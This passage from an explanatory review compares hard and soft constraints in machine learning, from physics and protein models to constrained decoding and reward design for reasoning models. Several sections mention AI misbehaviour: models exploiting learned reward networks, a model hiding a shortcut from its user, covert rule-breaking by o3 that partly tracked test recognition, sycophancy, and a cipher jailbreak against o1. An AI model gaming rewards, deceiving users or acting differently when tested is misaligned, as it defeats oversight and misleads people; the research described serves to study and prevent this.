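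A network can conserve energy and still get individual predictions wrong, because errors of +3 and −3 in two terms cancel in the energy budget. The architecture-constrained network was the most accurate on the total heating term in the energy law, but not on that term's individual components. The architecture also guarantees only the conservation laws. In a much warmer climate, the network would still conserve energy, but Beucler and colleagues caution that it might not predict well.

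### Logical rules

A semantic probabilistic layer does for logical rules what the fixed layers do for conservation laws. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, define the probability of an answer y as

p(y|x) = q(y|x) c(x, y) / Z(x).

Here q is the network's distribution, c is 1 if the answer satisfies the rule and 0 otherwise, and Z rescales the result. In the earlier example with three outputs, the permitted combinations had probabilities of 0.504, 0.054 and 0.024. The semantic loss penalizes the network because their total, 0.582, is less than 1, whereas the layer divides each probability by that total. This gives 0.866, 0.093 and 0.041, and invalid answers get a probability of 0.

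Ahmed and colleagues tested the new layer on finding the lowest-cost route across maps from the computer game Warcraft II. An ordinary network produced a valid route 56.9% of the time and exactly the right one 55.0% of the time. Adding the semantic loss raised these figures to 61.2% and 59.4%. With the new layer, every route was valid and 78.2% were exactly right. On the smaller grid task that Xu and colleagues had used, the layer found the right path 37.6% of the time, compared with 28.5% for the semantic loss.

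Some of this improvement comes from something other than making the rule hard. The layer can represent correlations between outputs, which the other networks in the comparison treated as independent. As with the semantic loss, the layer's valid outputs were less likely to be correct than the ordinary network's. In the Warcraft task, about 78% of the layer's valid routes were correct, against 97% of the ordinary network's, although many of the layer's wrong routes were nearly optimal.

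### Strict formats and reasoning in language models

A format with room only for the answer prevents a language model from writing out its working. *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) proves that this can limit what the model can compute. A model with a fixed number of layers does a limited amount of computation per token, and if it may write only "yes" or "no", it has to decide in a single step. It then cannot solve some problems, such as finding whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets, unless two classes of problems that most researchers believe are different turn out to be the same. With room for working, a suitably built model can carry out any step-by-step computation, one token per step. The proof covers only formats with a finite number of possible answers.

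Their method, also called CRANE, lets the model reason freely until it writes an opening marker, then enforces the grammar until the closing marker. They tested it on school-level word problems whose answers are formulas. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters:

| Method | Correct | Valid formula |
|---|---|---|
| Free output, no working requested | 27% | 89% |
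| Grammar enforced throughout | 29% | 99% |
| Free output with working | 29% | 82% |
| CRANE | 38% | 94% |

Across nine models, CRANE was 2 to 10 points more accurate than unconstrained output with written reasoning steps, and 3 to 18 points more accurate than enforcing the grammar throughout.

Later researchers disagree about why strict formats reduce accuracy. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, mainly blame the instruction in the prompt. Across six open-weight models, asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, while blocking tokens accounted for only 1.6. Reddy and colleagues found the reverse on competition mathematics. Their largest model answered 76.0% of problems correctly with a plain prompt, 70.8% when the prompt described the format, and 47.6% when the decoder also enforced it.

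A plausible explanation is that the formats differed. Lee and colleagues used formats with room for reasoning, while the format that Reddy and colleagues give as an illustration has a single field for the answer. A model that is only asked for a single-field format can still write out its reasoning first, but it cannot if its decoder enforces the format.

Both groups recommend letting the model reason before formatting the answer. Reddy and colleagues have it write an unconstrained draft, then produce the constrained answer with the draft in view. On school mathematics, this raised a 1-billion-parameter model's score from 15.2% to 39.0%. But on the competition problems, their largest model reached 58.6%, still below its 76.0% with a plain prompt. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Constraining*, combine the two stages in a single response by switching on the constraint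 when the model writes a trigger token.

*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by several of the same researchers, defends token blocking itself. It proves that if the prompt and the reasoning are fixed and the format permits the correct answer, blocking tokens cannot make that answer less likely. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.5, a wrong but valid answer 0.3 and an invalid one 0.2. Removing the invalid answer raises the probability of the correct one to 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. In the paper's experiments, constraints on content helped more consistently than constraints on format. One task was to join the last letters of four names, and the content constraint required exactly four letters. After one small model had reasoned freely, enforcing this constraint together with the format raised its accuracy from 60.7% to 66.1%.

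The proof does not cover constraints on the reasoning itself, and small models may have trouble reasoning and formatting at once. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) tested three models with under 3 billion parameters. Enforcing an answer-only format raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100% but lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. The share of answers that were both correct and usable by software fell less, from 12.0% to 11.0%, because many of the correct unconstrained answers were badly formatted.

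In a second test, a model turned requests into calendar entries. Every entry was valid with or without enforcement, but the share of correct entries fell from 91.5% to 48.0% when the decoder enforced the format. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting. This is puzzling because blocking invalid tokens should not change an output that is already valid. The enforced format may have differed in some detail, such as spacing or field order, from what the model would have written without enforcement.

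Lee and colleagues found little or no loss in most recent closed models. But *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.7 lost 5.3 points on AIME, a mathematics competition close to the limit of its ability. The loss in capable models may therefore not show up on easier tests.

### The reply from advocates of soft constraints

Advocates of soft constraints answer that exact enforcement requires a rule that someone can write formally and is always true. Much human knowledge meets neither condition. Even the simple citation rules of Chang and colleagues had exceptions, so enforcing them strictly could reduce accuracy.

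The guarantees above also depend on the rule being true. In the flux example, the projection reduces the squared error by 12 if the true total is 100. If the total of 100 came from a faulty meter and the true total is 106, the same projection increases it by 12. In the proof by Nguyen and colleagues, a model has no chance of giving the correct answer if the format excludes it. They allowed only whole-number answers to a set of school mathematics problems, which is harmless if every correct answer is a whole number but would rule out a correct answer of 2.5.

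Engineers who prefer hard constraints still use soft ones in some cases. *Physics-informed machine learning for combustion* (2025), a review, recommends considering hard constraints first, but accepts soft ones when the requirement is not strict, or when a hard constraint is difficult or very cumbersome to build or makes training much slower or less successful. *Mixed data-source transfer learning for a turbulence model augmented physics-informed neural network* (2026) enforces boundary values exactly but uses a soft constraint to fit measurements, because these contain noise and outliers.

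Rules about reasoning are especially hard to enforce exactly. A grammar can ensure that a step is a well-formed formula, but not that the step is sensible. When Nguyen and colleagues forced models to begin with "Let's think step by step", accuracy generally improved, but one model lost 6.6 points on competition mathematics. They note that a constraint on reasoning may exclude other valid routes to the answer, and that nobody may know enough to identify the good routes in advance.

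## The case for learning without stated domain knowledge

If nobody can identify the good routes in advance, a designer can leave out the rules and rely on training to find the routes. The best-known argument for this is Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay on 70 years of AI research that starts from the falling price of computation. During a single research project, a team has a roughly fixed amount of computing power, so adding human knowledge looks like one of the few ways to improve a system. Over a slightly longer period, far more computing power becomes available, and methods that can use it outperform those that rely on added human knowledge. Sutton names two such methods: search, which examines many possibilities, and learning.

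The evidence is historical. In 1997, a chess program that relied on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, dismaying the many researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Go programs had similar success about 20 years later, once they combined search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods based on hidden Markov models beat systems built on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. In computer vision, deep networks replaced methods that looked for edges and simple shapes.

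According to Sutton, built-in knowledge always helps at first, but progress then levels off, and the knowledge can even hold back further improvement. His argument therefore predicts gains from rules in small experiments. Evidence against it would have to show that those gains last as data and computing power grow.

The earlier one-parameter example shows how a rule can limit what a model learns from more data. Suppose the true value is 3, the expert's rule gives 1, and λ is 9. With one accurate measurement, θ is 1.2. If the data loss is an average over the measurements, as it usually is for neural networks, θ is still 1.2 after a million of them, and the extra data can't help until someone lowers λ. If the loss is instead a sum over n measurements, θ = (3n + 9)/(n + 9), which reaches about 2.98 at n = 1,000.

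Sutton accepts that knowledge and computation need not conflict, but thinks they usually do in practice because they compete for researchers' time. His essay argues mainly against building in theories of how people think, though it also advises against building in ideas about space, objects and symmetries. The argument applies less clearly to the conservation of energy, which is not a theory of thinking. The vision networks that Sutton praises still keep a few built-in assumptions, including convolution. He also supports his argument with four well-chosen successes without counting all the attempts, so it needs testing on particular cases.

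### The sentiment rule, re-tested

Hu and colleagues reported that training a neural network with a teacher built from a rule for "A but B" sentences raised accuracy on film reviews by 1.6 points. This seemed to show that a network could absorb stated knowledge. Krishna, Jyothi and Iyyer (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Encoding Logic Rules in Sentiment Classification*, checked how much of the gain was due to chance.

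A number called the seed determines a network's random starting weights. Krishna and colleagues trained the plain network with 100 different seeds, using labels for whole sentences only. Its accuracy ranged from 83.47% to 87.20%. That spread is more than twice the gain reported for the teacher, so comparing single runs could easily mislead. The researchers then ran the original code, which also uses labels for phrases, with 100 seeds for each version.

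| Version | Reported accuracy | Average of 100 runs | Average on "A but B" sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 87.2% | 87.66% | 80.25% |
| Trained with the teacher | 88.8% | 87.97% | 82.17% |
| Rule applied only at prediction time | 87.9% | 88.73% | 89.56% |
| Both | 89.3% | 88.77% | 89.13% |

The teacher's gain fell to 0.3 points, or about six test sentences. The full method kept 1.1 points of its reported 2.1-point gain. Nearly all of that came from applying the rule to the finished network's predictions, so training had put very little of the knowledge into the weights.

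Krishna and colleagues also tested ELMo without the rule. ELMo is a set of word representations from a language model trained on millions of sentences, and its representation of a word depends on the surrounding words. With sentence labels only, switching to ELMo raised average accuracy from 85.98% to 88.89%. On "A but B" sentences, accuracy rose from 78.69% to 86.51%, compared with 83.40% for the plain network with the rule. Adding the rule to ELMo raised overall accuracy by 0.07 points, which was not statistically significant.

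ELMo had apparently learned much of the rule from text. Krishna and colleagues measured the KL divergence between each model's predictions before and after applying the rule. It averaged 0.27 for the plain network and 0.13 for ELMo, so ELMo's predictions were already closer to what the rule required.

The third row of the table can be read as support for rules. The rule added more than 9 points on the sentences it covers, without a language model. With phrase labels, the plain network plus the rule scored 89.56% on those sentences, above ELMo's 86.51% with sentence labels only. The comparison is unfair because the labels differ, but it suggests that the rule was still useful when a network could classify the clauses well. The rule also has exceptions. When nine people rated each sentence again, applying the rule slightly lowered accuracy on the sentences with the most agreement among raters.

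### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Chemists know a great deal about which shapes are impossible. For example, the bonds between atoms have nearly fixed lengths, and two atoms cannot occupy the same space.

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 used this knowledge as a soft constraint, and only late in training. The network places each amino acid as a separate rigid piece, with nothing holding neighbors together, so it can refine every part of the chain at once (*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, 2021). In the final stage of training, a violation loss penalized impossible geometry, including wrong bond lengths and overlapping atoms. After prediction, a separate program adjusted the atoms using a standard model of the forces between them, which removed the remaining violations but did not improve accuracy on either of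 two standard measures.

A later experiment had a similar result. *Interpreting forces as deep learning gradients improves quality of predicted protein structures* describes a version of AlphaFold 2 trained with a loss based on physical forces. Its structures had fewer clashes, which made them more chemically plausible, but their accuracy did not change significantly.

AlphaFold 3 covers DNA, RNA and small molecules as well as proteins. In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) explain why they dropped the violation loss and the special geometry of amino acids. The penalties needed careful tuning, and the geometry was awkward to extend to molecules in general. They had also found that removing most of the complexity from that part of AlphaFold 2 reduced accuracy only slightly. They also dropped built-in rotational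 symmetry, the kind of assumption Sutton advises against.

They used diffusion instead of these rules. During training, they shifted the atoms of a known structure by random amounts, and the network learned to predict the original positions. It had to learn local chemistry, such as bond lengths, to correct small shifts, and the overall shape to correct large ones. To make a prediction, the network starts from random positions and removes the noise step by step.

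AlphaFold 3 was more accurate than specialized tools in all but one category, and more accurate on protein complexes than the previous AlphaFold. This shows that a system can reach high accuracy without a violation loss, but not that dropping the loss helped, because so much else changed at the same time.

AlphaFold 3 made some errors that a chemist would rule out immediately. Many molecules are chiral, meaning they have two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. On a benchmark of 428 proteins with small molecules attached, 4.4% of AlphaFold 3's predictions had the wrong chirality, even though its input included the right form. It also sometimes produced overlapping atoms, and occasionally whole overlapping chains. Abramson and colleagues reintroduced some chemical knowledge when choosing among predictions. For the benchmark, they generated 25 structures per target and divided a structure's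 score by 100 if its small molecule had the wrong chirality or clashed with the protein.

Choosing among predictions cannot help if all of them are invalid. *Inference-Time Projection for Physically Valid Biomolecular Diffusion Models* (Qurat-ul-ain, Teh and colleagues, 2026) reports that for 26% of the 66 targets in one set, none of five AlphaFold 3 structures passed a broader set of physical checks.

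Later systems therefore brought physics back at prediction time. Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues (2025), in *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling*, describe an open-source model similar to AlphaFold 3. Boltz-1x, their version with added physical terms, steers each prediction away from impossible structures. It removed almost all the physical errors while maintaining accuracy. Such steering takes more computation as the number of noise-removal steps and candidate structures grows, according to *Few-step Cofolding with All-Atom Flow Maps* (2026). *Physically Valid Biomolecular Interaction Modeling with Gauss-Seidel Projection* (2025) instead makes validity a hard constraint in both training and prediction, and its method needs only two noise-removal steps where comparable models use 200.

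Qurat-ul-ain and colleagues avoid retraining by projecting the network's current estimate towards a valid structure in roughly the last 40 of 200 steps. They require atoms in different chains to be at least 85% of the sum of their radii apart. For two carbon atoms with radii of 1.7 ångströms, that is 2.89 ångströms, so if the atoms are 2.49 apart, the projection pushes each one 0.2 away from the other. To keep the corrections small, they cap each atom's movement at 0.45 ångströms. With this method, two models reached 100% validity on five benchmarks without losing accuracy and with almost no extra computing time.

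The timing matters because the network kept only about 8% of a correction at the next step. The effect still built up, and by the end the overlap in the network's uncorrected estimates had fallen by 80%. Corrections made only in the earlier, noisier steps had almost no effect.

Learning from examples was enough to find the molecule's shape, but it did not guarantee valid chemistry. A program can check bond lengths and overlaps between atoms without knowing the true structure, so this knowledge is easy to add after training.

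### Weather forecasts

Standard weather forecasting solves equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. Learned models train on decades of past weather, without these equations, to predict the next state of the atmosphere from the current one. They then use each prediction as the next input.

Sha, Schreck and colleagues (2025), in *Improving AI weather prediction models using global mass and energy conservation schemes*, trained one such network, FuXi, on data from 1979 to 2018. They compared its forecasts for 2020 and 2021 with those of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), whose physical model they say is widely recognized as the best in operation. FuXi had lower errors on most measures of wind, temperature, pressure and moisture, and by day 10 its errors on these were roughly 5% to 10% lower.

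The network's rain forecasts were about 20% worse over the first two days, and it predicted drizzle in very dry places, such as the South Pole and parts of Africa. Squared error encourages this blurring. If 10 millimeters of rain will fall on one of ten equally likely places, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 1 millimeter in all ten.

Learned weather models can also produce physically impossible results, such as negative humidity. The energy budget of the FuXi forecasts was out by around 10¹⁶ watts, or roughly 20 watts for every square meter of the Earth's surface. Sha and colleagues added four correction steps after the network's output, in this order:

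1. Replace negative values of quantities such as rainfall with zero.
2. Rescale moisture so that the total mass of dry air stays constant.
3. Rescale rainfall so that the global water budget balances.
4. Rescale temperature so that the global energy budget balances.

Each rescaling multiplies the values at every location by the same number. If the forecast has 100 units of rain worldwide and the water budget allows 98, the rescaling cuts rainfall by 2% at every location. The steps were in place during training, like the fixed layers in the climate model of Beucler and colleagues.

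The energy error fell by a factor of ten million, to around 10⁹ watts, and the forecasts improved. The benefit for wind, temperature and pressure became clear after day 4 and grew with time. For rain, the corrected network was slightly worse than ECMWF's model up to day 3 and 5% to 7% better after that, mainly because it predicted less false drizzle. A plausible reason is that the first step sets any negative rainfall to zero, so the network no longer has to predict exactly zero for a dry place.

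This result supports both sides. The network beat the physical model on most measures without any equations, yet adding a few lines of physics improved it. Physics had also shaped its training data, because the historical record, called a reanalysis, combines observations with an earlier version of ECMWF's physical model. Sha and colleagues also scored all the forecasts against this record, which may favor a network trained on it.

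The record does not conserve energy or mass exactly either. The unconstrained network's errors in both were about as large as those in its training data, so it seems to have reproduced those errors. Collecting more data of the same kind would probably not remove them.

### Rewarding only the answer

DeepSeek applied this view to reasoning by training R1-Zero with a reward that did not depend on the content of the model's reasoning. A program compared the model's final answers to math problems with the known answers, and ran its code for programming problems on test cases.

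The training method compares attempts at the same question. The model writes 16 answers, and each one receives

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and receive a reward of 1, and the rest receive 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of about 1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes correct attempts more likely and wrong ones less likely. Every step in an attempt gets the same advantage, so a correct answer reinforces all the steps that led to it, including any bad ones. If all 16 attempts fail, none is better than the average, and the model learns nothing from the question.

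With this method, R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. *DeepSeek-R1* also describes an unsuccessful attempt to use a process reward model, a second network that scores each step of the reasoning. DeepSeek's researchers give three reasons for abandoning it:

- It is hard to define what counts as a single step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Labels from other models may be unreliable, and people cannot label enough steps by hand.
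- The model being trained learns to exploit the scoring network's mistakes. Retraining that network takes more computation and complicates the whole process.

They add that the scoring network was good at picking the best of several finished answers, but that its benefits during training were small compared with the extra computation it required. Their discussion of this attempt contains no measurements, and they caution that their failure does not show the approach cannot work. The third reason applies to any learned reward, including one that scores only the final answer, so they used no learned rewards for reasoning tasks.

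The evidence that human reasoning patterns limit a model is weaker. To make R1 more readable, DeepSeek first trained it on thousands of examples of more human-like reasoning. An early version scored 59.0% on AIME, well below R1-Zero, and the researchers attribute the gap to the small number of examples. After further training, the final R1 scored 79.8%, slightly above R1-Zero, despite having started from human-like examples.

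Outcome rewards also depend on a capable starting model. In DeepSeek's early experiments, models with 7 and 16 billion parameters did not improve meaningfully on AIME. A model with 32 billion parameters reached 47.0% through reinforcement learning, but 72.6% when trained instead on answers written by R1. One likely reason is that a weak model rarely answers hard problems correctly, so training has few correct answers to reinforce.

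For tasks such as writing, where no program can check the answer, DeepSeek used learned rewards based on human preferences, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage of training. Training on them for longer led the model to exploit them. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, suggests that even this limited use was feasible only because the earlier stages had established the model's reasoning.

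### Where learning without rules does best

In each of these cases, the learner had a lot of data or could generate its own. ELMo drew on millions of sentences, FuXi on 40 years of weather at six-hour intervals (about 58,000 states of the atmosphere), and R1-Zero on its own attempts at problems with known answers. By contrast, the citation task of Chang and colleagues had only five labeled citations and no unlabeled ones. A dozen rules added 13 points of accuracy there, and more computing power could not have supplied the missing information about what dates look like in other citations.

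The learner also needs a reliable measure of success, and people usually have to supply it. R1-Zero's answer checker and code tests are human knowledge too, but they describe a correct result instead of a correct way to reach it. More training may not help if the measure is flawed. FuXi's drizzle, for example, was a good way to minimize squared error.

Finally, learned models do best on cases that resemble their training data. *Boltz-1 as a force field* (2026) notes that models of the AlphaFold 3 type remain limited on unfamiliar examples and in capturing physical laws. Chirality, or handedness, is one example. Natural proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed (L) amino acids rather than their mirror images (D). In tests on unusual amino acids, *HighRes_Builder* (2026) found that AlphaFold 3 got the chirality right only about 64% of the time and consistently predicted D-amino acids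 as L, although its chirality error rate on the original benchmark was just 4.4%. *Physical Implausibility of Carbohydrate Ligands in Results of Deep Learning-Based Cofolding Methods* (2026) points out that nobody had broken the benchmark figure down by type of molecule, although sugars have far more chiral centers than most. A stated rule does not depend on how often a form appears in the training data. For small molecules, the projection of Qurat-ul-ain and colleagues restores whichever form the chemist specified.

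## The case for training language models to reason acceptably

R1-Zero's reward gave equal credit to every attempt that reached the right answer, whatever its steps. Supporters of training the reasoning itself object that some errors and dangers lie in how a model reaches an answer. A medical model might recommend the right drug after misreading a test result, and rewarding the answer would then reinforce the misreading too. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026), a survey of more than 250 papers, calls this problem pathway corruption. A model might also finish a task while planning to hide a shortcut from its user, and a check on the finished work could miss the plan. Supporters therefore argue that people should state what acceptable reasoning looks like and train models to reason that way.

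### A price on violations in the steps

The simplest way to do this is to put the usual soft-constraint formula into the reward:

reward = outcome − λ × violations in the steps.

The outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model attempts a question four times, once for each combination of a correct or wrong answer with compliant or violating steps. Each violating attempt breaks one rule. DeepSeek's training method reinforces attempts that score above the group's average and discourages those below it.

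| Attempt | Reward at λ = 0.3 | Reward at λ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, compliant | 1 | 1 |
| Correct, violating | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| Wrong, compliant | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, violating | −0.3 | −1.2 |
| Group average | 0.35 | −0.1 |

No penalty weight λ discourages both the correct attempt that breaks the rules and the wrong attempt that follows them. At λ = 0.3, the correct attempt scores well above the group average, so training makes it more likely despite the penalty. At λ = 1.2, the correct attempt falls just below average and the wrong one rises just above it, so training reinforces a wrong answer because its steps follow the rules. The group average is (1 − λ)/2, so the switch happens at λ = 1, where both attempts score exactly average and training reinforces neither.

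The penalty also does nothing if every attempt breaks the rule. Each reward and the average reward then fall by λ, so the differences that drive training stay the same. A model that never reasons acceptably has to learn to do so some other way, such as from written examples.

One way to avoid the trade-off is to judge the steps only when the answer is right. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a method for programming tasks that adds a reward for good reasoning only if the final program is correct. If the penalty in the example works the same way, both wrong attempts receive 0. At λ = 0.8, the four rewards are 1, 0.2, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.3, so only the correct and compliant attempt is above average. The same is true for any λ between 2/3 and 2. The drawback is that the model gets no feedback on its reasoning when its answer is wrong, which is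 when it may need that feedback most.

### Feedback on each step

Someone has to find violations in a model's reasoning before a reward can count them. Process supervision began with people marking the steps of mathematical solutions. In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues compared it with outcome feedback on school-level word problems. Outcome feedback produced about as many correct final answers with fewer labels, but correct steps required process supervision or a learned reward that imitated it. In their best system, 3.4% of correct answers rested on faulty reasoning, compared with 14.0% in the best earlier system.

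The following year, Hunter Lightman and colleagues collected about 800,000 human judgments of single steps and used them to train a process reward model, the kind of step-scoring network that DeepSeek later tried. When this network chose among 1,860 attempts at each competition-style problem, its choice was correct 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a network trained only on final answers. The experiment tested how well the network picks from finished solutions, a use that DeepSeek also found worthwhile, but not what happens when a model trains against the network's scores.

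A common reward for each step in that kind of training is the logarithm of the scoring network's estimate of the probability that the step is correct (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). A step rated at 90% receives −0.11, and a step rated at 10% receives −2.30. Ten steps rated at 90% total −1.05, which is the logarithm of 0.35, the chance that all ten are right if errors are independent. The model thus learns which step lowered its reward. But *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that if the network favors plausible-looking steps over valid ones, the model may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

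Human labels are expensive, so most developers of these networks now look for automatic ones. In a standard method, described in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a model finishes the solution many times from a given step, and the step's score is the share of continuations that reach the known answer. If 6 of 8 continuations succeed after step three and only 1 of 8 after step four, step four probably contains a mistake. These labels can still be worse than those from people or from a strong model acting as judge. One reason is that they measure whether the solver can recover from a mistake, so an arithmetic slip can get a high score if a capable solver notices and corrects it.

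Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, try to avoid step labels. Their model reads a solution, reasons about it, marks each step as right or wrong, and then predicts whether the final answer is correct. Its reward depends only on that prediction. Checking the steps carefully tends to improve the prediction, so training also reinforces the checking. Using 3,200 solutions labeled only by outcome, they trained a 4-billion-parameter model that did well on ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in mathematical reasoning. The method assumes that the steps help to predict the outcome. If a model can guess the outcome without reading the steps, the reward does not train it to label them correctly.

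Process supervision has not replaced outcome rewards. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that strong process reward models are hard to build and that poor annotations can distort conclusions about how well a model reasons. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), which compares the two kinds of reward in small models, cautions that step feedback can make reasoning needlessly long unless it is combined with some overall limit. Pan and colleagues recommend plain outcome rewards for mathematics and code, where a program can check the result, and process rewards for tasks where the quality of the steps is critical.

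### Domain knowledge in the reward

Pan and colleagues think a correct final answer is too weak a training signal in medicine, finance and chemistry. Flawed reasoning that reaches the right diagnosis for one patient can harm the next, a plausible figure derived from bad logic is no use to an analyst, and fluent text may describe a molecule that cannot exist. The reward therefore has to include what specialists know about good reasoning in their field.

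In finance, Fin-PRM scores each reasoning step for factual accuracy, correct procedure, importance to the result and coherence. It then scores the whole solution for its answer and for how much of the relevant knowledge it covers. In medicine, MedReason-Embed deals with deciding whether a patient needs a scan, since an unnecessary one may expose the patient to radiation. Its reward mirrors the intermediate steps an expert would take, based on published imaging guidelines. In chemistry, MPPReasoner uses software to check whether the model has correctly identified the parts of a molecule and properly applied principles such as hydrophobicity, the tendency of some molecules to repel water.

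Some of these rewards encode knowledge more firmly than others. Software can check whether a molecule contains a particular group of atoms. To score coherence or correct procedure, Fin-PRM relies on judgments such as those of a stronger language model, which may share the errors of the model being trained. The survey explains how the rewards work but does not compare each one with a version of the same system rewarded only for outcomes, so it makes a stronger case that these fields need such knowledge than that current rewards supply it.

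### Reasoning from a written policy

Much professional knowledge already exists as written guidance. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) presents a method, developed by Melody Guan and colleagues, for training a model to reason from such a text. The text in this case was the company's safety policy, which says which requests the model should answer, refuse or handle with care. The method has four steps:

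1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Give it prompts together with the relevant part of the policy, and have it write a chain of thought and an answer. A second model, which also has the policy, scores the results, and only good ones are kept.
3. Remove the policy from the prompts and fine-tune the model on what remains. The reasoning still refers to the policy, so the model has to learn its content.
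4. Use reinforcement learning to improve the model's use of its reasoning, with the second model grading its responses against the policy.

In the last step, Guan and colleagues hid the chain of thought from the grader so that training would not reward reasoning for looking good. Only the fine-tuning in step 3 acts directly on the text of the reasoning. The method therefore shows the model examples of acceptable reasoning and then rewards the result, but it does not penalize violations in the reasoning steps.

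Earlier methods also used written rules. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model uses a list of principles to criticize and compare answers, and those judgments become training data. OpenAI points out that the trained model never receives the principles and has to infer them from examples. A model that knows the policy can apply it to cases the examples did not cover. In one case, a user asked in a simple cipher how to take website payments that the police could not trace, and told the model not to print the decoded message. OpenAI's o1 decoded the request in its chain of thought, recognized the trick, compared the request with the policy and refused.

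OpenAI tested o1 against GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all leading models in 2024. The o1 model resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, better than the others. It also did well at answering harmless questions that sound dangerous. A model can easily improve on either measure by refusing more or less often, so improving on both is stronger evidence. But o1 was also better at reasoning than the other three, so comparing the models can't show how much of the difference came from the policy training.

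Later work has extended the idea. In 2025, Bronson Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 to reason from a short specification against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%, although they found evidence that the model behaved better partly because it recognized tests. In *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026), Hu, Datla and colleagues argue from experiments on models' internal activity that ordinary safety training teaches models to reject harmful prompts without working out why they are harmful. They propose fine-tuning on examples of safety reasoning. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) trains a weaker model on a stronger model's safety reasoning, and traces the remaining unsafe behavior to the weaker model as it was before this training.

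### Principles supplied after training

Deliberative alignment fixes the policy during training, so a hospital or bank that wants its own rules would have to retrain the model or put the rules in the prompt with no assurance that the model would follow them. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (Bell, Zhang et al., 2026) instead trains models to reason about whatever principles they receive. The model drafts an answer, criticizes the draft against the principles, decides whether to keep or revise it, and writes a final answer. Training prompts came with random selections from a pool of 125 principles, such as giving information in an age-appropriate way, so that the model could not just memorize one list.

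The model first learned this format from examples written mostly by GPT-4.1. During reinforcement learning, a judge model then compared each revision with its draft, and each draft with an answer from the untrained model. Without the second comparison, the model could have earned a reward for improvement by writing a bad draft and fixing it. Other rewards covered format and length. Training rewarded the critique through the revision it led to, and did not separately score whether its arguments were sound.

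Bell and colleagues trained five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and tested them on 16 principles not used in training. A judge model preferred the trained models' answers in 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons with the untrained models, which had the same principles in their prompts. Against untrained models also told to criticize and revise their drafts, the trained models won 66.8% to 86.9% of comparisons. They also did better in medicine and finance, which the training did not cover, although one model's win rate in finance was 51.5%, within the margin of error of a tie.

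Part of this improvement came from revising more often. The trained models revised over 90% of their drafts, while some of the prompted models revised far fewer. When Bell and colleagues counted only the cases where both models had revised, the win rate for one 32-billion-parameter model fell from 84.5% to 58.6%, which is within the margin of error of 50%. For Tulu-3-8B, it fell only from 86.9% to 82.9%, so that model seems to have learned to revise better. Like the judge, human raters favored the trained model, preferring it in 85% of the comparisons they saw. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that their results cannot rule out that some final answers do not follow from the reasoning shown.

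The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, accepts that reasoning from a policy works well for its intended purpose of stopping a well-intentioned model from making mistakes within a fixed set of rules. But if the rules are wrong, or the model does not share their purpose, better reasoning about them only makes it better at doing the wrong thing. One reader replied that industrial operators know equipment can safely exceed its stated limits in an emergency, because the engineers left a margin, but the manuals never mention it. A model trained on the manuals would lack this knowledge, which operators pass on to one another.

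### Consistency between answers

Some requirements on reasoning concern how a model's answers relate to each other. Suppose two users ask whether the same business plan is sound, but one mentions being proud of it and the other mentions having doubts. If the model praises the plan to the first user and criticizes it to the second, each answer may look reasonable alone. Only comparing them reveals the fault, known as sycophancy. Pres and colleagues propose training on such comparisons. They define a score φ for a set of related questions and answers, equal to 0 if the answers stand in the required relation and −1 if they don't. For sycophancy, the answers must have the same meaning.

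Posterior regularization with this score allows only distributions whose average φ is at least 0. Every set of answers then has to be consistent, as with the strict rules of Huang and colleagues. Most existing work approximates this in one round, by sampling answers from the model, keeping the consistent sets and fine-tuning on them.

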